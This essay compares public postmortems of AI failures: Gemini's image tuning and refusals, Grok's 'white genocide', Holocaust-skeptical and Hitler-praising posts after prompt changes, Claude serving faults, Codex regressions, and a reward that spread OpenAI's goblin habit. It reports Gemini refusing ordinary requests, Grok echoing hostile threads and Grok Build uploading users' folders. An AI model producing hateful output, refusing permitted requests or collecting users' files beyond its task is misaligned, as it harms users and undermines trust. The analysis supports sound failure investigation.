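He wrote that Google had trained the smaller model on examples that a third language model generated from pages of written instructions about diversity. If this is right, an engineer could not have guessed from the word "tuning" that editing those instructions would have no effect until Google generated new examples and retrained the smaller model.

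Solana's sources were anonymous, his article is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, and Google has not confirmed the design he described. The design is technically plausible, however. Google later documented a similar component for developers in Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, which describes a language model that adds detail to requests for Imagen and is switched on by default for some versions of Imagen 3 and 4. Google says the component is meant to produce better pictures, and the page is not evidence of what Gemini did in February 2024.

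There is fairly good evidence that Google changed the requests, but only poor evidence of how. None of it explains the refusals well. Adding words to a request can produce a wrong picture, but a written refusal needs another cause, such as the chat model's training or a filter.

### Tests, approval and measures of success

Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back. He did not describe the tests Google had run before the first release, so a reader can't tell whether Google never tried asking Gemini for a medieval king or tried it and released the feature anyway. He did not say who had approved the release, and he set no measure of success, such as a share of historical requests that Gemini would have to get right.

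Google's leaders were somewhat franker elsewhere. Co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience in San Francisco that the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'*). In an internal memo reviewed by NPR, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised staff "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming" (evaluations, and attempts by testers to provoke failures) (NPR, carried by Michigan Public, 2024, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*). Neither man described a particular test or decision, but a competitor would have learned more about why the checks failed from Brin's remark than from the official statement.

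Solana also reported that people had warned the Gemini team about the problem before launch. If so, Raghavan's statement lacks candor as well as depth, because he presented the fault as an oversight. But one outlet's anonymous sources are not enough to establish that the team was warned. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, gave Platformer a more charitable guess, that the people doing this work at Google probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available.

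### What Google disclosed when the feature returned

Hassabis had hoped to have the feature back within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to PhoneArena's *Google's Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time*. It returned six months later, in late August, when Google began offering pictures of people to paying subscribers, in English, with the new Imagen 3 model. Google's announcement, *New in Gemini*, describes the repair in one sentence, which mentions "technical improvements", better evaluation sets, red-teaming and clear principles for the product. The company did not say what the improvements were or give any results.

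There are some figures in the technical report, *Imagen 3*. Google generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and classified the people by apparent age, sex and skin tone:

| People shown | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest skin tones (1–3) | 71% | 59% |
| Tones 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Darkest tones (9–10) | 0% | 0.3% |
| Apparently female, where the sex was clear | 30% | 36% |

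This test measures whether a model shows a range of people in response to an open-ended request, which Google's tuning was meant to ensure. It can't detect when a model shows a range for a request that shouldn't produce one, so the Gemini of February 2024 might well have scored better than either model in the table.

The month before, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) had shown how to test for the actual fault. The researchers added instructions about diversity to requests for historical pictures, using OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the open model Stable Diffusion, and compared the race and sex of the people drawn with the historical record. With the instructions, both models drew more varied people and became notably less accurate. When the researchers also supplied relevant historical facts, accuracy rose above its original level. If Google had published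 the same comparison for Gemini before and after the repair, competitors would have had evidence that a repair was possible and some idea of how much variety was lost.

### Google's explanation of AI Overviews

Three months after the Gemini statement, Google explained the public failures of another product in much more detail. The product was AI Overviews, short answers that a language model writes at the top of Google's search results. Soon after Google released them across the United States in May 2024, users found them recommending glue to keep cheese on pizza and treating "How many rocks should I eat?" as a serious question.

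Google's *AI Overviews* explains step by step how the answer about rocks came about. The feature is designed to show only information that appears in top web results. Almost nobody had written seriously about eating rocks, so the search system had little to choose from, a situation Google calls a "data void". One of the few pages available was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the overview repeated it. The answer about glue came from jokes on discussion forums. After reading this, an engineer working on any product that summarises search results could check it for both weaknesses the same day.

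Google also said its tests before launch included red-teaming, evaluations on samples of typical searches and a trial on a share of real traffic. Practically nobody had searched for advice on eating rocks before the screenshots spread, so a sample of typical searches would not have included such a search. Google then listed several of the more than a dozen repairs it had made, such as better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of forum posts where they could mislead.

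The evidence that these repairs worked is thin. Google reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million distinct searches that showed an overview, but that figure covered only harmful or obscene content, and an answer can be badly wrong without being either. Google also claimed that overviews were about as accurate as an older search feature, but gave no figure for either. A June 12 photo caption in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still called glue on pizza a "persistent recommendation", which casts a little doubt on the repairs.

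| Question | Gemini images, February 2024 | AI Overviews, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Named: "tuning" to show a range of people | Specified: a wide release of answers built from top web results |
| How did that cause the failure? | Named: the tuning ignored exceptions, and the model grew too cautious | Specified: satire filled a data void, and forum jokes passed as advice |
| Why did the checks miss it? | Absent | Specified: the tests used typical searches, and these were rare |
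| Who decided to ship, and on what evidence? | Absent | Absent |
| What shows that the fix works? | Absent, and only named in August | Named: a list of repairs, and a figure for a different problem |

Google's account of AI Overviews shows that it could give a good explanation of a failure within weeks. The kind of fault probably made a difference. Anyone could follow the link from an overview to the satirical page, so Google revealed little by describing it, and much of the blame fell on other people's websites. Gemini's failure came from Google's own choice about how to depict race, in a system that outsiders couldn't inspect. The account of AI Overviews is deeper but not necessarily more candid, and Google spent a good part of it complaining about faked screenshots.

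### The case for a short statement

There is a decent case for leaving out the technical details, as Raghavan did. Google had already switched the feature off, so users did not need them to protect themselves, and a day after the pause its engineers may not have known much more. The practical lesson also holds whichever design Google used. Raghavan's examples come close to a test plan. A request for football players should produce a variety of people, a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that, and a request for people in a historical setting should produce an accurate picture. A competitor could try a few hundred such requests on its own product without knowing anything about Imagen 2.

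Competitors also knew the likely technique. OpenAI had announced in July 2022 that it was adjusting its image generator to show more varied people, and Ars Technica had noticed something similar in Meta's Imagine in December 2023. Imagine also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, according to Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*. Engineers at those companies could probably guess better than the public what "tuning" meant.

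But competitors could already have learned most of this lesson from users' screenshots before Raghavan wrote his explanation. He mainly added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group, which Platformer had asked the company to say the day before. A competitor whose product failed the same test would still have had to find the cause on its own. Google may have had legal or competitive reasons for staying vague, but haste can excuse only the February statement, not the single sentence in August.

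## xAI's published prompts and its account of Grok's antisemitic posts

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Grok replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, when users tag its account. One user had asked how often the streaming service HBO had changed its name, and another wanted to check a baseball player's salary. South African courts have rejected the genocide claim, which Musk has promoted for years. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted a short statement late on May 15.

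### The "unauthorized modification" of May

xAI wrote that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of the X bot. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policy. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the promises that followed. xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team would watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

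The company did not quote the edit, name the person who made it or say what happened to them. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* called the statement "far from precise" about the culprit and the technical details. An instruction about South Africa should mainly affect questions on that subject, so the wording would have helped competitors understand why this one had a wider effect. Perhaps the edit told Grok to raise the subject everywhere. Or perhaps xAI's software placed the instruction so close to each user's question that the model treated it as part of the question, which would need a different fix.

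xAI also said that the person had circumvented an existing review process, but not how. A shared password, an emergency procedure and a boss whom nobody wanted to stop would each call for a different safeguard.

The same edit may have had a second effect that xAI did not mention. On May 15, Grok told a user it was skeptical that six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the edit could have caused this, since it reportedly told Grok to be skeptical of mainstream narratives. The evidence for that wording is a prompt that Grok recited, and xAI had not clarified whether the two episodes were connected.

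The company had been more forthcoming about a smaller incident in February, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and that Musk was not involved. So by May, when xAI promised to make review compulsory, it had known for three months that one person could change the live prompt alone. The promise was sensible, but most software companies already review changes to their code, and competitors could have thought of doing the same for prompts on their own.

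### What xAI said happened in July

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later the bot was praising Hitler. Asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it chose him, and it also made insinuations about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI published its explanation on Grok's own X account in the night of July 11 to 12. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. According to xAI, events went as follows:

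1. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated a "code path" upstream of the bot, meaning software that does its work before the model answers.
2. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, old ones that xAI no longer meant to use.
3. On the morning of July 8, xAI noticed bad replies and began to investigate. It disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would make it about 3 p.m.
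4. Engineers ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions to find the lines responsible.
5. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt on GitHub.

The old instructions formed quite a long list. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reposts the statement, includes one that called Grok "maximally based", internet slang for being unafraid of what others think. TIME's *Elon Musk's AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok's 'Horrific' Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes others, which told Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. From this list, xAI's engineers picked out three lines as the main culprits:

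- One described Grok as telling it like it is, with no fear of offending the politically correct.
- Another told it to work out a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response".
- The last told it to answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post already contained.

xAI then described three effects, although it did not match them neatly to the three lines. Grok sometimes ignored its "core values" and gave unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user, which sounds like the work of the third line. Grok also reinforced leanings that users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. And it put matching the earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. xAI blamed that last effect on an instruction to "follow the tone and context", a phrase that appears in none of the lines it quoted but is presumably a loose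 version of the second. It gave no separate effect for the line about offending people, which got most of the attention in the press.

The explanation makes good sense for a bot that works in public threads. Before Grok replies, its software gives the model the thread along with the instructions. An instruction to reflect the thread's tone produces friendly remarks in a thread about soup, but in a thread of Nazi jokes it amounts to an instruction to write another one. A company that tells its model to copy the tone of the surrounding text lets whoever wrote that text decide how the model behaves. Engineers at other companies could check their own prompts for such instructions, including ones that seem to have nothing to do with politics.

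### Repeating the experiment

A competitor would have needed the reward weights and a training run to reproduce OpenAI's sycophancy problem, but a prompt is only text, so anyone who can send instructions to a model could test its effect. They could collect a few hundred hostile threads, ask the model to reply with and without the three lines, and count the hateful replies. The same test would work on other companies' models and would cost little.

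Reproducing Grok's exact failure would be harder because xAI did not publish the threads it had tested, the precise model version or the full prompt the model received on July 8. It also gave no results from its ablations, so readers do not know how many hateful replies remained after engineers removed each line, or whether they tested lines in pairs.

No outsider seems to have published a test of the three blamed lines, on Grok or on any other model. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the closest experiment, which The New York Times ran. Reporters used Grok's programming interface to apply xAI's system prompts from various dates and ask 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016,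 but with the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

The Times analysis, in a passage reprinted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), found that by July 11, changes to the prompt had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. So a few sentences in a prompt can change a model's politics considerably, though not always in the direction the writer wanted. The experiment supports xAI's general claim that instructions can cause this kind of failure, but the reporters measured political opinions and did not try to make Grok praise Hitler.

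### The other prompt change

xAI had also changed Grok's public prompt over the July 4 weekend. The new version told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, set out the sequence that most observers had in mind that week, in which xAI made this change and the antisemitic posts followed. Willison, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, also guessed on July 10 that these lines were the root of the problem.

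Two days later, xAI blamed different lines. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison reported that he had looked for the one about offending people in the history of the published prompts and had not found it. xAI had promised in May that the public would see every change, but by its own account, Grok ran for 16 hours in July on instructions that the public had never seen.

xAI's explanation could still be true. The repository dates only from May, so it would not include instructions that xAI had retired before then. The company could also have kept the instructions in another part of its software. But it did not say where they had been, when Grok had last used them or who had written them, and nobody outside the company could check its explanation.

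The timing supports xAI's account. The public change was in place by July 6, but the most notorious posts came on July 8, after the old instructions had gone live. The public change clearly also had some effect, but the result was a political slant far from Nazism. On the morning of July 8, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

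Both sets of instructions may have been needed to produce most of the hateful replies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers test 1,000 hostile threads and get no hateful replies without either set, 2 with only the public change, 10 with only the old lines and 80 with both. Removing the old lines cuts the count from 80 to 2, so an engineer could in good faith call them the main cause. But removing the public change instead would have cut it from 80 to 10, which she would miss unless she tested all four combinations. xAI did not say whether its engineers had done so.

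Grok's earlier behavior is another reason to suspect a combination of causes. If the instructions were deprecated, Grok had presumably run on them before, apparently without calling itself MechaHitler. Something else must have changed, such as the model, the public prompt or the posts that users were sending it. xAI did not discuss this. Its handling of the public prompt is hard to interpret, since it briefly withdrew the permission to be politically incorrect and then restored it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a revised version that required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". xAI evidently thought the permission safe enough to keep, but the tighter wording suggests it had some doubt about the original.

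Musk had offered a simpler explanation on July 9, saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easily manipulated. That fits Grok's replies to the many users who were trying to provoke it, but fits less well with the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, it sometimes made without being asked.

xAI's account is probably true but incomplete. The company quoted embarrassing instructions that outsiders had not found, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted to deflect blame. But the account omits that xAI had deliberately loosened the public prompt days earlier, which makes the failure look more accidental than it probably was.

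### Whether the model had a part in it

xAI also claimed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers Grok". In a narrow sense this may well be right, because a faulty update can add text to a prompt without touching the model's parameters. A reader could also take it to mean that any model would have done the same with those instructions, and xAI gave no evidence for that.

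The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the whole episode on a prompt. Other models, he wrote, cannot be pushed into racism and Nazism with a small change of instructions. He argued that even if the prompt unlocked the behaviour, it could do so only because xAI took a looser approach to safety. Bicking had no test to support his claim about other models, and Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. The two views are compatible, because a prompt can have a large effect on any model while post-training still determines how far the model follows it.

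Grok's training gives some reason for concern. According to Mahadevan, its training material includes posts from X. In June 2025, Musk had asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training, and the replies included the false claim that second-hand smoke does not exist. It is unclear whether xAI used any of the replies before July. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* quotes xAI's first statement after Grok's antisemitic posts, which said the company could "update the model where training could be improved". This seems to conflict with xAI's later claim that the model was not involved, though it may have been only a stock phrase.

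One result of the Times experiment favours xAI. The version of Grok sold to businesses, which lacks the instructions used on X, answered the political questions much more neutrally, much as ChatGPT and Gemini did. The slant on X therefore came largely from the prompt. But a model's ordinary behaviour is weak evidence of how easily someone can push it into extremism. Researchers could test that by giving several companies' models Grok's old instructions and the same hostile threads. If only Grok praised Hitler, its training was part of the cause.

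### What a prompt repository can show

A public record of prompts lets anyone see what a company asked its chatbot to do and when the wording changed. Reporters could also use the old prompts to test the effect of each version. xAI made particularly good use of its repository in mid-July 2025, when it explained two faults in its new model, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. xAI published the exact changes meant to stop this (Willison, 2025, *xAI*). It told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and soon added "even when asked". Competitors could therefore see the first fix and that xAI had found it insufficient, but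 not how well the second one worked.

The prompt Grok receives can still differ from the one in the repository. The published files are templates, and a program fills in their gaps and applies their conditions each time somebody uses Grok. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese article that reprints the prompts xAI released in May, includes one for Grok 3 with a passage about remembering past conversations. The program inserts that passage only if a setting called "enable_memory" is on, and the published text does not show who had it on. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, so two people could get different prompts from the same template. On July 8, the additional text came from code outside the template, so a reader who checked GitHub that afternoon would not have seen it.

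xAI also had to copy each new prompt into the repository by hand. Willison called that process "clearly not adequate for the job" and advised xAI to have the repository update itself whenever a new prompt went live. That would prevent somebody from forgetting, but it would not by itself have caught the July fault, because the system would have published the template and left out the old instructions. To catch those, xAI would have to publish the assembled prompt, with private details removed.

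xAI seems never to have put some of its prompts in the repository. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website was revealing the instructions for several characters, including one that xAI had told to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. This would hardly have been news if xAI had already published those instructions.

A published prompt also contains no information about training. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that additional training or some other control was responsible. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked xAI to disclose such controls too.

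### The repository and xAI's disclosures in 2026

The repository fell out of date fairly quickly. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page listed the repository's last update as September 2. In September 2026, it listed November 18, 2025, although xAI had updated most of its other projects within the previous two months. xAI had probably stopped publishing Grok's prompts, since it is hard to believe that they had not changed for ten months. Meanwhile, the number of open questions and complaints from the public had grown from 46 to 66. Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, was the only major AI company to publish the system prompts of its chat products, so he evidently no longer counted xAI.

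The last update also came before the scandal over Grok's sexualised images in early 2026. xAI set up the repository to make changes to Grok's instructions public, but competitors cannot find any changes there that the company made in response to the scandal.

In July 2026, xAI responded to a different failure by publishing code. Users discovered that Grok Build, its tool for programmers, could send xAI's servers the entire folder they ran it in. One user reported that it had taken his passwords, documents and photos. xAI disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete the data. Willison (2026) recounts in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that within about a day the company had released the tool's whole codebase. He had seen no official explanation of why the tool uploaded the folders. Engineers can now study the program in more detail than any postmortem would give them, but the code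 doesn't show why xAI wanted the files or who approved collecting them.

### Grading the 2025 accounts

| Question | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Named: an edit to the prompt, with its wording withheld | Reproducible for the prompt: the old instructions, quoted. The code update is only named |
| How did that cause the failure? | Named: the edit told Grok how to answer on a political topic | Specified: three lines made Grok copy hostile threads |
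| Why did the checks miss it? | Named: somebody circumvented review | Absent |
| Who decided to ship, and on what evidence? | Absent | Absent |
| What shows that the fix works? | Named: the earlier prompt and promises of new controls | Named: removal of the old code, with no measurement |

The July account has the only "reproducible" rating in the table because a competitor can put the old instructions into a prompt and test their effect. The rating is slightly generous, since the account omits the model version and surrounding text, which could change the result.

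xAI disclosed less about its process in July than in May. Less than two months earlier, it had promised compulsory review of prompt changes, but it did not say whether anyone had reviewed the July 7 update. The new review may have covered people editing the prompt but not code that added text to it. xAI had also promised a monitoring team, yet it noticed the bad replies in the morning, left the bot running until about 3 p.m., at least three hours later, and did not explain the delay. Its repeated trouble with prompts suggests that even the company that suffers a failure may not learn enough from it.

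A competitor could still design a safeguard from what xAI disclosed. The competitor could save the complete prompt that its model receives, compare it with the approved version after every software update, and stop the release if they differ. In July, that comparison would have revealed the old instructions before Grok answered anyone.

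## Accounts that traced a fault to its technical cause

xAI quoted the instructions it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts but published no results from its experiments. Two months later, Anthropic went further in explaining why its chatbot Claude had been giving some users worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which the company published on September 17, traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run Claude. None of them came from the models' training.

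The company's first notices gave much less detail. One, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, described a bug affecting "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with a greater impact from August 29. In a status page notice on September 12, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic promised a technical postmortem the following week. The postmortem reported that the bug had affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. It also disclosed that about 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had sent at least one message that went to the wrong kind of server. "A small percentage" may have been accurate for the month as a whole, but few readers would have guessed either figure from it.

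### Three faults at once

| Fault | Dates | Share affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From August 5, fix begun September 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | August 25 to September 2 | Not given | Rollback, and a new test for unexpected characters |
| The likeliest next word could disappear | From August 25 or 26 (the post gives both), to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | Not given | Rollback, then a more exact calculation |

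The first fault involved the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic was preparing servers for a much longer window and accidentally sent them some short requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, and many more short requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message reached the wrong server would probably have later ones sent there too. Anthropic did not explain why servers set up for long texts gave worse answers to short ones, which a competitor preparing a longer window would particularly want to know.

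The second fault affected servers running on TPUs, Google's chips for AI. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Someone asking a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Anthropic did not identify the faulty setting.

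Anthropic explained the third fault in far more detail, including pictures of the code. Before picking a token, the software keeps only the most likely ones, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 99 or 99.9 percent. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally lost the most likely token, and added a workaround. Engineers later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format to save time.

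Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.3012 and 0.3008. The 16-bit format that Anthropic used rounds both to the same number, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Two steps of the calculation can then rank them differently, and the most likely token can be dropped.

In late August, Anthropic fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. The software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly, and this method should have made mistakes only among unlikely tokens. But it returned completely wrong results with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use, and sent the compiler's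 engineers a short program that triggered the bug.

The company also disclosed what it had not established. It had confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, and user complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. The company could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as well.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic tested changes on benchmarks and released them to small groups first. It admitted that these evaluations were too noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

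An average test score can easily hide a routing fault. As a rough illustration, suppose Claude normally gets 70 percent of test questions right, but only 50 percent on the wrong servers. If 0.8 percent of questions are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 points, while chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.4 points. Even if 16 percent are misrouted, the expected score falls by only 3.2 points, which an engineer might dismiss as chance. Testing each group of servers separately would reveal the 20-point gap at once.

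The share of requests affected also understates the share of users affected. If one message in a hundred is misrouted at random, a user who sends 35 messages has about a 30 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer. Sticky routing concentrates the bad answers on fewer users, each of whom gets many more of them.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the live service and better tools for investigating complaints.

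### Later accounts of coding tools

OpenAI soon received similar complaints about Codex, its own tool for programmers. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report written with the Codex team, described several small causes and found no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and accuracy fell each time. In fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions, a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose made Codex switch languages mid-answer.

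The team also reported what it had ruled out. It found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model and concluded that they were harmless. It tested two months of prompt changes and every version of the tool since 0.40, and found no loss of quality. Negative results like these are rare in public postmortems and save other engineers time, but they can be wrong. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch says he later traced a fault to a security measure that OpenAI had added to the program's start-up, and that the first affected version came out on October 1, a month before OpenAI's report. This is his own account, but he links to the public code changes, so others can check it.

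In April 2026, Anthropic explained a second run of complaints in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. As Willison (2026) noted in a blog post with the same title, the models themselves were not to blame. Anthropic had made three changes to the product around them:

- On March 4, it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. At high effort the tool sometimes seemed to freeze. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays, but users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
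- On March 26, it began deleting the model's old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to save the cost of processing it again. Because of a bug, the tool then deleted reasoning on every later turn, and Claude forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. They withdrew the line on April 20.

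Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the second of these faults. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle, and an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. When Anthropic later gave its newer model Opus 4.7 the faulty code and enough of the surrounding code, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

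Anthropic gave only one figure from the prompt experiment and did not name the test behind it. It also wrote that the line setting word limits had done harm "in combination with other prompt changes", but did not identify those changes. A competitor can try the same limits, but may see no drop in performance if its prompt lacks the other changes.

The account did not convince one user quoted by Fortune (2026), who accused Anthropic of having "gaslit" its customers and of admitting the problem only on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. There is no evidence that Anthropic timed the post to coincide with that release. Its assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models needs qualifying, because it had knowingly chosen a default that made answers slightly worse on its own tests. It did explain the choice to users inside the product at the time.

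### A habit traced to a reward

The faults described so far were in code, settings or prompts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, traces a change in its models' behaviour to their training. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked how often particular verbal habits appeared. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but did not consider the increases especially alarming.

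Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt alone might have explained this, so OpenAI examined the training data. It compared how the reward signals had scored answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

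OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. Researchers tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by almost the same proportion in each, though from a much lower starting point without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it. Training on the model's own answers could then reinforce the habit, and a search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

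This is good evidence, but it does not fully isolate the cause, because the comparison held only the task constant. Answers with goblins may have been more playful overall, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again. It also did not say how much higher the scores were, or report training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared.

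The evidence that the repair worked is even weaker. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. Nerdy had accounted for two thirds of those mentions, so they would have fallen even without further training. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions and published a command that lets users remove that instruction.

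### Why code faults are easier to explain

An engineer can usually isolate a code fault, reverse the change and test again. Anthropic, for example, restored its old token-selection code within days of finding the problem. But undoing a training change may require retraining the model at great expense, and several changes may have interacted, as in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

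The goblin case shows that a behavioural fault can still have a traceable cause, but this one was unusually easy to trace. Researchers can simply count a word, but they have to judge whether an answer is flattering or just kind. The goblins were also concentrated under one personality, which OpenAI had given its own reward, whereas the GPT-4o update changed the model for everybody.

Having more time also helped OpenAI trace faults to their causes. It wrote its longer GPT-4o post about a week after the faulty release, but it published the goblin explanation more than five months after its first count. Delay harms competitors, who may be making the same mistake in the meantime. OpenAI has since adopted a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour early. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company intends to publish even if it has not fully explained or corrected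 what happened.

Code faults can also be hard to trace. Anthropic's compiler bug changed when engineers tried to observe it, and the Codex team never found one main cause. A company's ability to vary one component at a time and measure the effect seems to matter most. This is usually easier with a line of code or a prompt than in training, but a company can make it more feasible in training by keeping separate records for each reward and each group of users.

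### What a competitor can use

Most of the specific repairs would help few other companies. Switching to the exact method of token selection helps only companies that use the same approximate method on TPUs, and a corrected compiler would protect those companies even if they had never read the postmortem. Anthropic's correction to how Claude Code deletes old reasoning does not directly help a tool with different code.

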